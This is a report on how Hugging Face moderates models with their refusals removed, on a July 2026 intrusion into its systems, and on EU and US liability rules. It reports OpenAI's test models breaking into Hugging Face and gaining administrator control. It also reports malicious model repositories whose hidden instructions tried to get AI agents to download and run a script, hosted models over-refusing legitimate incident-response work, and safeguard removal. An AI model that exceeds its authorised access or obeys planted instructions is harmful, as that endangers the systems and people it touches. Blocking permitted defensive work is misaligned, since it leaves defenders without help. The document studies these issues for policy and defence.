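The Hub has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how platforms like the Hub make and enforce rules. Gorwa and Veale found that hosts hesitate to remove a model that might have a good use, and prefer to make it harder to find or run.

| Measure | Effect on the Hub | Once copies exist elsewhere |
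|---|---|---|
| Model card or warning label | People can read about known dangers before they download | Works only if whoever copies the model also copies the warning |
| Lower ranking | Fewer people come across the model while browsing | No effect |
| Switching off the demo and one-click deployment | Casual visitors can't try the model in a browser | No effect on people who can run a copy |
| Access on request | The uploader can ask who people are and turn some away | Fails once one approved person shares a copy |
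| Disabling or removal | Nobody can download the model from that page | Existing copies go on working, and anyone can upload one again |
| Account suspension | One account can't upload anything more | Other people can still upload the same model |

Access on request is usually less strict than it sounds. The uploader can require people to accept terms and give contact details before downloading, but Gorwa and Veale point out that the platform doesn't verify those details, and suggest that the result may be "friction theatre". Meta used a stricter version for Llama 2, giving Hugging Face a list of approved email addresses. The uploader also decides whom to let in, so access on request offers little protection when the uploader is the person who removed the model's refusals.

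Even removing a model from the Hub has limited effect, because copies can remain available elsewhere. In a malware case from November 2026, Malspark found five harmful model repositories on the Hub, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Two contained a Windows trojan, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. At least four of the five were advertised to people looking for models without refusals. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five, but Ollama, another source of downloadable models, still offered an identical copy of one file, and the file's page there showed 173 downloads.

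Malware is an easy case for a host because hardly anyone defends it and a digital fingerprint can identify an exact copy of a file. Fingerprints don't work as well for a retrained model, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, explains in its guide *Hugging Face* that the company also works with the security firm Protect AI to scan uploaded files for malicious code, and that users can see the results before downloading. But these scans don't show whether a model will write malicious code when asked.

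### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face's first major dispute over a modified language model came in June 2022, when the company had no content policy covering such models. Yannic Kilcher, a researcher and YouTuber who later co-led OpenAssistant, had retrained EleutherAI's GPT-J on a dataset of more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for far-right hate. He let the model, GPT-4chan, post on the board more than 30,000 times and then uploaded it to the Hub.

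A graduate student tried the online demo four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he didn't support the experiment but that the model could stay if Kilcher added clearer warnings and switched off the demo and one-click deployment.

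Hugging Face's staff then blocked access to GPT-4chan completely. They had looked for a licence or access control that would limit the model to research, but found none that would work. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers might indeed have used it to study or detect hate speech.

Delangue's first plan would have stopped curious visitors but not someone who wanted to run a hate bot, since that person could still download the model. Blocking downloads did more, because a newcomer then had to find a copy elsewhere or do a training run. It couldn't affect copies people already had, and a skilled person could repeat the training because GPT-J and the 4chan dataset were both public.

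### BLOOM and licences that restrict use

A month later, BigScience, a research collaboration that Hugging Face coordinated, released BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience tried to control misuse through the licence, which let people download and modify BLOOM but prohibited uses such as giving medical advice or impersonating someone. Anyone who published a derivative model had to pass the same restrictions on to its users.

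BLOOM's licence was a forerunner of the OpenRAIL licences, which Hugging Face promoted. Gorwa and Veale cite a count in which the share of the Hub's model repositories using OpenRAIL licences rose from 0.54% in late September 2022 to 9.81% four months later.

There appears to be no public case of anyone enforcing BLOOM's terms. BigScience couldn't monitor downloaded copies, and pursuing a breach it did learn about would have been expensive. Developers who attach such a licence to a model also have no duty to enforce it. If the host enforces the terms instead, it has to interpret many different licences, some of them vague. For instance, an OpenRAIL licence may prohibit undeclared "realistic" images of people, so a moderator has to decide whether a fake nude counts as realistic. Gorwa and Veale conclude that licences enforced this way are just a more expensive and less consistent form of content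 moderation.

Hugging Face has enforced other licences too. In 2023 it removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing, because the licence of some underlying software banned political activities. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that similar models of Joe Biden's voice stayed up. Hugging Face published a takedown request but redacted part of it, so outsiders couldn't tell who had complained. In 2021 GitHub, a software-sharing platform, had received a request to remove similar Xi tools because they broke Chinese law, but it apparently left many of them available outside China.

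One of the clearest examples of licence enforcement on the Hub was the removal of something that was probably satire. A ban on political use is much broader than BLOOM's restrictions, but enforcing BLOOM's terms would also have depended on who complained and how a moderator read the terms.

The licences of many models that now cause concern have no list of forbidden uses for Hugging Face to enforce. Examples are GLM-5.2's MIT licence and Z.ai's own licence for GLM-5.3. Hugging Face therefore has to rely on its own policy when someone uploads a version of such a model with its refusals removed.

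### Where the policy draws the line

Hugging Face introduced much more detailed rules for models in June 2023. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (Hugging Face, 2023) describes consent as a core value, including the consent of people whose identities a model represents. Among other things, the policy restricted sexual content made without explicit consent, all sexual content involving minors, malware, and the promotion of weapons development. Hugging Face said it would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it, and how people used it.

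The archive site ConductAtlas has a copy of the *Hugging Face Content Policy* dated April 2025, which was still in force in October 2026. Under the policy, Hugging Face can remove or disable content and suspend accounts, and users can appeal. It can also "unrank" content, which makes it less visible. One clause, which seems to apply to Australian users, requires uploaders to reduce the risk that a model could produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, whatever the model's maker intended.

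The policy on hacking prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that someone can remove a model's safeguards without designing it for any of these purposes.

Gorwa and Veale distinguish three things a host could judge: how a model's maker intended it to be used, how people have used it, and how they are likely to use it. Suppose two people upload identical copies of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, with its refusals removed. One describes it as a general assistant that answers everything, and the other as a tool for breaking into company networks.

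- If Hugging Face judges intended use, it removes only the second copy. This takes a few minutes of reading, but the uploader can change the description and try again.
- If it judges actual use, it waits for evidence that someone has attacked a network with Heron. It will rarely get any about downloaded copies.
- If it judges likely use, it treats both copies the same. But it has to test how well Heron can hack and estimate who will download it, which is a lot of work for each of 3 million models.

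Judging intended use is a reasonable way to catch obvious cases with little effort, and it avoids punishing people who remove refusals for ordinary reasons. But it doesn't assess danger well, because both copies of Heron can do the same things.

### Image tools that undress people

Any reasonable hosting policy would have excluded the image tools reported in June 2026. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes one user with more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of specific public figures, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. The tools were LoRA files for an image model that people used mainly for pornography. Hugging Face did not ask visitors to the tools' pages for their age.

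Hugging Face's policy already prohibited these tools, so the failure was in enforcement. The company had known about the problem for a year. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded to the Hub more than 5,000 models that Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had banned. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens more that summer. Hugging Face removed some of the reported tools, but most of the users Transformer had identified still seemed to have accounts in June 2026.

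Leaving those accounts open makes removal less effective, because the account holders are the people most likely to have copies and can upload them again. The 5,000 models also moved to the Hub only after another host had banned them, so uploaders can respond to one platform's strict rules by moving to a platform with looser ones.

The Hub also runs applications, called Spaces, that let people use a model in a browser without downloading anything. The watchdog AI Forensics tested nine highly ranked Spaces for editing images, and seven readily undressed a woman in a photo. Of the nearly 500 Spaces it reviewed, only 3% showed any sign of checking the images they produced, and none checked what users asked for.

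The researchers also created their own Spaces, which they did not advertise as sexual. According to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), 73% of the requests were sexual, and 83% of those, or about 60% of all requests, were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Women were the targets in 95% of these cases, and nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor.

Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue two days after AI Forensics published these figures. Her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026) refers to press reports in which Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image tools had adopted, but said it wasn't technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform. Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried to do either.

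Hugging Face's objection is partly right. Each Space runs code that its developer wrote, so there may be no single point where one filter could check every prompt. But the company could still deal with this problem by requiring a filter in any Space that edits photos of people, testing the most popular of these Spaces itself, and switching off those that fail. Spaces run on the Hub, so switching one off stops everyone from using it there.

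### The October removal and 6,500 other models

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3 that had its refusals removed and that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same person still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with most of its refusals removed, which users could download after accepting conditions. The uploader reported that this version refused 7.5% of harmful requests.

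That difference fits a rule about purpose, since the uploader advertised only the first model for attacks. But such a rule doesn't explain why the Hub still hosted several models in November that other developers had marketed for offensive hacking, including one whose creators claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer Transformer's questions about why it had removed one such model and not the others.

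The wording of an advertisement can be ambiguous, because "offensive security" is also a legitimate profession in which companies pay specialists to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. GitHub has long hosted Metasploit, a collection of working exploits that these specialists use, although criminals can use it too. Hugging Face may have had a good reason to treat these models differently, but without an explanation, uploaders can't tell what the rule is.

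Removing the GLM-5.3 derivative probably did little to limit hacking, because the original model was still on the Hub and refused none of the tasks in Irregular's simulated attacks. A version without refusals could make more difference for other kinds of harm, where the original refuses more often. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 complied with all the harmful requests in one set of tests after they removed its safeguards.

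The October removal concerned one model. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 the Hub hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, and that many were still there in November. The July total was roughly one in every 460 models on the platform.

The number is a rough guide to how common these models are. Uploaders choose the tags, so the count misses models without them, and it can include several compressed versions of the same model. It is a poor guide to how dangerous the models are, because it can include small models that would be of little use to an attacker, and a single derivative of a leading model could be more dangerous than thousands of old ones.

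If Hugging Face wanted to judge likely use, it could therefore start with derivatives of the few most capable open-weight models and leave the rest alone, which would be far less work than testing everything on the Hub. This approach would be easier to justify if the company applied the same test to the original models, since some of them refuse very few requests.

### Arguments over hosting safety-stripped models

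Many people who make safety-stripped models don't accept that they are removing a safety feature. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software that removes refusals, calls them "censorship" and says that removing them just "turns a model into an answering machine". Developers do build their own judgments into refusals, and those judgments are sometimes bad. Llama 2-Chat, for example, refused a request for a sweet recipe. People who run a model on their own computer can reasonably ask why a company's lawyers should decide what it will discuss.

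This argument is stronger for using a modified model privately than for publishing it. "Censorship" is also a misleading word for some refusals. A model that refuses to write ransomware doesn't stop its user from reading or saying anything, and the ransomware's potential victims never agreed to the risk.

Weidmann also says that most demand for these models comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Transformer article. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody can check it, because download counts don't record why people wanted the model. But some people do need these models for legitimate work. Security staff have to analyse malicious code and reproduce attacks, and a model may refuse to help because their requests look like an attacker's. Researchers who study refusals also need to compare models that refuse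 with models that don't.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models are useful for investigating software flaws, but he objects to how easily everyone else can get them. Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, he says, but that is different from offering the finished models to anyone on a mass scale. He calls the models "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and thinks people need to talk to Hugging Face about its role.

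Refusals may be easy to remove, as the study of 21 models found, but many would-be attackers don't know how or won't bother. With a ready-made download, they don't need to. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, calls the modified models "certainly problematic" and worries about open-weight models approaching the best closed ones, though his company sells protection against attacks.

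Counter-terrorism specialists make a similar objection and add that nobody can monitor a stripped model on private hardware. They also worry about people who radicalise themselves, since a model that never refuses can encourage them over many conversations, even if it gives them no information they couldn't find with a search engine. Some of these specialists strongly support open-weight models in general. They want hosts and companies that sell computing power to share responsibility, such as by checking customers who run stripped models at scale.

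Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doesn't think the benefits of models stripped of their safeguards outweigh the risks, and says nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, says he feels "a bit torn". He wants something between a model that its developer fully controls and one with almost no limits, so that people can customise a model without removing every safeguard.

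Hugging Face's statements support parts of both positions. In *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company acknowledges that openness brings more perspectives into research but also "the tension of less risk control". Its leaders have condemned non-consensual deepfake pornography as "massively harmful", but the company has been much less clear about models that no longer refuse requests.

Access on request might serve both sides better than the present arrangement. Hugging Face could offer the most capable stripped models only to security staff and researchers, after it or an organisation it trusts had checked their identities. Some approved users would leak copies, and the checks would cost money and exclude some independent researchers. But a newcomer would need more than a few clicks to get one of these models, which would address Woodward's objection to how easy they are to get.

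### What Nvidia's purchase would change

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Shareholders would receive about $11.9 billion, and up to $1 billion in shares would go toward retaining employees, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing. Regulators still have to approve the sale, which does not appear to have closed by early December 2026. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date.

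Until then, Hugging Face still sets its own rules. Afterwards, Nvidia could rewrite the content policy or hire enough people to enforce the existing one. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises in his announcement that the Hub will stay open to models "from every model builder" and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. He also lists safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia can help improve, but he doesn't commit to anything about which models the Hub will remove or who will decide.

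Nvidia could afford better moderation. Delangue said in June that Hugging Face's revenue had passed a rate of $100 million a year, which is small for a company that has to judge millions of uploads. Nvidia has a reason to keep the rules loose, because it sells more chips when more people run models on their own machines. But it also warns investors in its filing that governments could restrict open models and hurt the platform, and a scandal over models stripped of their safety tuning would make such restrictions more likely.

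Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models to the Hub, with more than 500. It would own the platform that decides how to handle derivatives of its own models and its competitors'.

GitHub had a similar conflict of interest after Microsoft bought it in 2018. In 2021, GitHub removed code that showed how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Microsoft had already fixed the flaws, but attackers were widely exploiting them. Security researchers often publish such code after a fix, and many of them suspected that Microsoft had influenced the decision. GitHub then put a draft policy out for public comment and, after objections, narrowed it to cases where attackers were using GitHub itself to deliver malware. Huang's announcement includes no promise to consult the Hub's users in this way.

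## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: refusals that blocked the defenders

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face's security team needed to work with attack code to investigate, but when it asked hosted models for help, the providers' safeguards blocked the work. The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines. The episode is a good reason for defenders to keep a capable model that nobody else can restrict. It is much weaker evidence that American companies should loosen their safeguards or that open weights make everyone safer, though some people took it as proof of those claims.

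### Analysing the attack

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion. The team shut the intruder out on 13 July, two days after the break-in, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. To find out what the intruder had done, the team had to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first sent this material to leading models through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. An investigator has to show the model this text, but an attacker who wants help with an exploit may send nearly the same thing. The safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish between the two. Hugging Face didn't name the models, but the DeepLearning.AI article identifies them as Anthropic's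 Claude Opus and Fable.

The blocks may well have come from filters around the models rather than the models' own training. Anthropic said its cyber safeguards for Opus automatically detect and block risky requests. Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story. Customers can't change either arrangement. GLM-5.2 had no outside filter on Hugging Face's own machines, and if the model had refused, the team could have retrained it.

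The team ran GLM-5.2 over the whole log to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis showed that the intruder had gained administrator control over parts of the internal systems and could have changed private source code. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets.

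By switching, Hugging Face also avoided sending the stolen credentials referenced in the log outside its own systems. Using a hosted model would have put copies on another company's servers while Hugging Face was still replacing the credentials.

Hugging Face's disclosure and its later technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describe using GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack, though some coverage, including AsiaOne's headline, credited it with helping to stop the attack. The disclosure doesn't say how much time the team lost to the blocked requests, or that the delay made the damage worse. The intruder had spread through several internal systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day. Having such alerts in place at the time might have limited the damage more than a model that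 refused fewer requests would have.

### The lessons people drew

Hugging Face concluded that before an incident, defenders should choose and test a model they can run themselves, so that they aren't locked out and don't have to send evidence elsewhere. The company added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was giving the providers feedback. Four days later, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) turned the advice into a guide to self-hosting. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, repeated the advice.

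Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote on X that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones". He also told Fortune that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Delangue's business depends on open models, but he is right about permission. Not having to ask for it is the main advantage of a self-hosted model in an emergency.

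The phrase "without restrictions" overstates what happened. Hugging Face names Z.ai's official release of GLM-5.2 and doesn't mention removing its refusals. The incident therefore supports the case for ordinary open-weight models, but it is not evidence that defenders need the models on the Hub whose safety tuning has been removed. Other kinds of security work may require those models.

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, argued that American companies gain nothing by limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models will do. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused. By this reasoning, the least restricted capable model anywhere would set the standard for all the others, even though GLM-5.2 would also have analysed the log for a criminal.

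American companies had a strong reason to keep their filters strict that summer, because they risked far more by helping one attacker than by turning away one investigator. Forlini notes that in June the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had got around Fable's cyber safeguards. It also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could show that its safeguards were robust.

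Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, drew the broadest conclusion. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), he calls the incident a clear example of why open models make cyber defence easier "and thus increase safety". The claim about defence is reasonable, but the claim about safety requires a comparison with what attackers gain from the same models, which Ng doesn't make.

Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues more narrowly that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American ones that refused. This slightly overstates the problem, because American open-weight models such as gpt-oss already existed, though the best Chinese ones were stronger. The problem is still real, and anyone proposing such a ban should consider it.

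### How far one incident goes

Other defenders had run into these safeguards before Hugging Face did. In April, the security researcher Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described asking Claude to look for interesting patterns in new settings for a common programming tool. Anthropic's system blocked the request as a violation of its usage policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.4, the same month, after some of its security partners reported refusals in legitimate work.

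These cases make it likely that the problem is fairly common, but they don't show how often it happens or how much harm it does. Meta's over-refusal test for Llama 2-Chat used prompts that were nothing like a log of a real intrusion. Sherman wants benchmarks that draw on the experience of working security staff. A useful benchmark would give the same logs to open-weight models and to hosted models with and without special access, then record how often each refused and how accurate the results were. It would also need to include attackers posing as investigators, because otherwise a filter that accepts everyone would get the best score.

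Hugging Face was also an unusually well-equipped victim. It employs people whose job is to run large models, and it had the hardware to run one with roughly 750 billion parameters. A commenter on the disclosure asked whether a company without such hardware could manage with a 27-billion-parameter model. Another replied that four small Nvidia desktop machines could run GLM-5.2. Many companies could afford these, but they would still need someone to set up the machines and check the analysis.

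Some evidence before the incident suggested that GLM-5.2 was suited to this work. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that the model performed competitively in outside tests on specific security investigation tasks. A security team would still want to test it on one of its own past incidents, where the team already knows what happened.

### Access programmes for vetted defenders

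A filter that reads only the prompt can't reliably tell an investigator from an attacker. A provider can do better if it also knows who is asking, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had programmes for this before July.

Through Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI checks who defenders are and then makes its filters less likely to block their approved work. It still prohibits them from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for security teams. In June it began letting approved security companies use this access to protect their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). That could help a small business that can't apply itself because it has no security staff.

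Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the incident. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it had brought the company in and encouraged other defenders to apply. Anthropic didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked whether its safeguards were hindering security work.

Anthropic expanded its own programme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, on 6 October. In July it had one level of access, which covered only Opus and Sonnet models, so approval would not have applied to Fable. Some uses, including large-scale data theft and ransomware, stayed blocked for everyone who applied through the standard form. The programme now has three levels. The lowest, Defense Access, explicitly includes incident response and malware analysis, is open to individuals as well as organisations, and extends to the more powerful Mythos models. The two higher levels are for teams that attack systems with the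 owner's permission. Anthropic doesn't link the change to Hugging Face.

| | Defense Access to Claude | An open-weight model on the defender's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Getting started | Anthropic aims to decide within two days | No approval, but the defender has to install and test the model |
| Blocked requests | Fewer, though some permitted work may still trigger a block | No outside filter, and the defender can retrain a model that refuses |
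| Logs and credentials | Go to a hosted service, normally with data retention | Stay in-house |
| Losing access | Anthropic can withdraw it if it sees a policy violation | Nobody can switch off the copy |
| Hardware | The provider supplies it | The defender buys or rents it |

Prior approval would probably have prevented many of the refusals in July, but applying during the attack would have helped much less. The intruder was inside for two days, and Anthropic now aims to process an application in the same amount of time. On some plans, an administrator must then switch on the access. Like Hugging Face's advice about open models, an approval programme is most useful to companies that prepare before an attack.

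Even with approval, Hugging Face would have sent the credentials outside the company. Anthropic generally requires data retention so that it can look for misuse, although organisations with an existing exemption can avoid it for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. A company investigating a break-in may still prefer not to send the evidence to anyone. If Hugging Face had used an OpenAI model in July, it would have sent the logs to the company whose models had attacked it, before either company knew those models were responsible.

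Vetting also makes approved users a target. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, supports verified access but concedes that an intruder can steal an approved user's credentials and that an insider could misuse a self-hosted model with its safeguards off. Ondrejka is an executive at a company that sells AI software to the military, and says he has a commercial interest in the access rules. Anthropic's conditions partly address credential theft. Defense Access already requires a second login factor and API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will no longer accept long-lived keys at all.

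Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, told Reuters that companies should give different users different capabilities instead of refusing everyone or removing the safeguards. That seems right for hosted models. But a defender who relies on such access would still be wise to keep an open-weight model ready, because the hosted service may unexpectedly block a request or be unavailable.

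### What attackers gain from the same model

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know whether the intruder had used a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. It pointed out that the attacker followed no usage policy in either case. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, made the general argument to Reuters that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can get capable models puts them at a disadvantage.

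The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own models, whose refusals OpenAI had reduced for the test, so neither explanation was right. The incident is therefore poor evidence about which tools criminals use or how much open weights help them. The SANS Institute thinks attackers are probably already using open-weight models to avoid commercial restrictions, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

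Investigators sorting a log also need much less hacking ability than attackers breaking into a well-run company. GLM-5.2 was good enough to sort the log, but it was much worse at building exploits than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the intrusion. An open-weight model may therefore be useful to investigators for some time before it is among the best tools for attack. However, GLM-5.3 soon narrowed the gap in exploit building, and an attacker doesn't need the best model against a badly protected target.

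Even if a model helps both sides equally, attackers may benefit sooner. Ondrejka notes that attackers use whatever works, while American defenders have to go through procurement, compliance and audits. A hospital could take months to approve a model that a criminal downloads in an afternoon. Defenders also have advantages, such as full access to their logs and code, and the right to repair their systems. Which side gains more probably depends on how quickly ordinary organisations adopt these tools, and the experience of a leading AI company is weak evidence of that.

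Most of OpenAI's changes afterwards concerned its own models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) describes stricter isolation from the internet and training that rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible. OpenAI also now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

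OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage, and restricted researchers' access to it. It could do this because it held the only copy of the weights. In the same review, OpenAI says it expects many other models to reach similar skills soon, including open ones that no developer can withdraw.

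## The EU AI Act and United States bills: who answers for a modified model

European Union law places most of its duties on the company that first trains a general-purpose model. Someone who retrains the model takes on duties only if the change is very large, and hardly any community project comes close to that threshold. The United States has no federal law on who is responsible for a modified model. Three proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and one of them would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. Rules like these apply to the original developer, the only party that can act before the weights are public, but they may hold it responsible for changes it can't prevent.

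### What a model's provider owes in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses the word "provider" for whoever develops a model and puts it on the European market. According to the European Commission, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider has four basic duties:

- write technical documentation and give it to regulators who ask
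- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

A provider who releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the documentation or supply the information for other companies. The reasoning is that outsiders can examine an open model themselves. They can't tell from the weights what the model was trained on, so the provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Hugging Face published such a summary for SmolLM3.

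A model with published weights qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets people use, change and redistribute it. The Commission doesn't accept licences that forbid commercial use or set limits based on the number of users. GLM-5.3 probably wouldn't qualify either, because its licence makes the largest resellers pass a safety review, but GLM-5.3 Flash should, because it is under the MIT licence.

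The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training exceeds $10^{25}$ calculations. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or expecting to, according to PPC Land. They must also test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. An open licence does not lower these risks and may raise them. The Act's preamble lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that affect systemic risk, and says compliance may be harder to secure after an open release.

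When several organisations build a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator but can be the collaboration itself, according to the law firm Freshfields. If BigScience released BLOOM today, Hugging Face would probably have the provider's duties, because it coordinated the project.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on who counts as a provider. Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant for the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk" (quoted in PYMNTS). The Commission generally presumes that a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to meet this threshold.

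The imaginary model Heron shows why. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens the model is trained on. Heron has 30 billion parameters. Suppose its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and the hobbyist who made Heron-Cook used 20,000 recipes and kitchen questions of about 500 tokens each and went through them three times. The costs below assume $2 per chip-hour and a chip that manages $4 \times 10^{14}$ calculations a second.

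| Training | Tokens | Calculations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, original training | 15 trillion | $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.75 million |
| One third of that, where a modifier becomes a provider | 5 trillion | $9 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.25 million |
| Retraining on 300 million tokens | 300 million | $5.4 \times 10^{19}$ | $75 |
| Heron-Cook | 30 million | $5.4 \times 10^{18}$ | $7.50 |

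The hobbyist would need more than 160,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. The 300-million-token run, which is as long as the retraining that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood, also falls far short of it.

Modifiers often can't find out how much computing power the original training took. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other. For Heron, the lower threshold corresponds to about 185 billion tokens of training and $46,000. So a company can become a provider after much less training if it builds on a model whose developer doesn't disclose this information than if it builds on a well-documented one. Hobbyists still fall well below both thresholds. A typical Zephyr training run took at most four hours on 16 A100 chips, which even at top speed is more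 than 400 times below the lower threshold.

A modifier who crosses the threshold is responsible only for the modification, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025). The summary also explains that the threshold applies only to outsiders. When the original developer retrains its own model, the result is part of the same model's lifecycle, and the developer remains responsible for it.

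A threshold based on computing power can spare small projects paperwork, but it is a poor measure of danger. A run that costs less than a restaurant meal can remove a model's refusals, while a company could spend a million dollars teaching the same model Portuguese. The Commission has some room to deal with this. Orrick describes the threshold as an "indicative criterion", and systemic risk is one of the three things a change can affect. The Commission could therefore argue that someone who stripped the refusals from a very capable model had become a provider, however little computing power the change took, though it would still have to identify the person behind the account.

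### Hosts, deployers and enforcement

Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who uploads a model to an online repository can be its provider, but the repository doesn't become one by storing it. A host such as Hugging Face has duties under a different law, the Digital Services Act. It must give people a way to report illegal content and can become liable if it knows about such content and doesn't act quickly. These duties help with a tool for making sexual images of children, but much less with a model that merely answers every request, because such a model may be legal.

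A company that builds a product on someone else's model is responsible for the product, while the model's provider keeps the duties for the model, as PPC Land explains. The hobbyist's cooking website, for example, would have to make clear to visitors that they are talking to a machine. But if the original developer has explicitly excluded the EU, a company that puts the model into a product for the European market becomes the model's provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A small company could then have to provide a summary of training data it has never seen.

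The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order changes, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 2, have until August 2027 to comply. The duties applied to gpt-oss from its release on 5 August 2025.

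The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, such an order could stop only new downloads.

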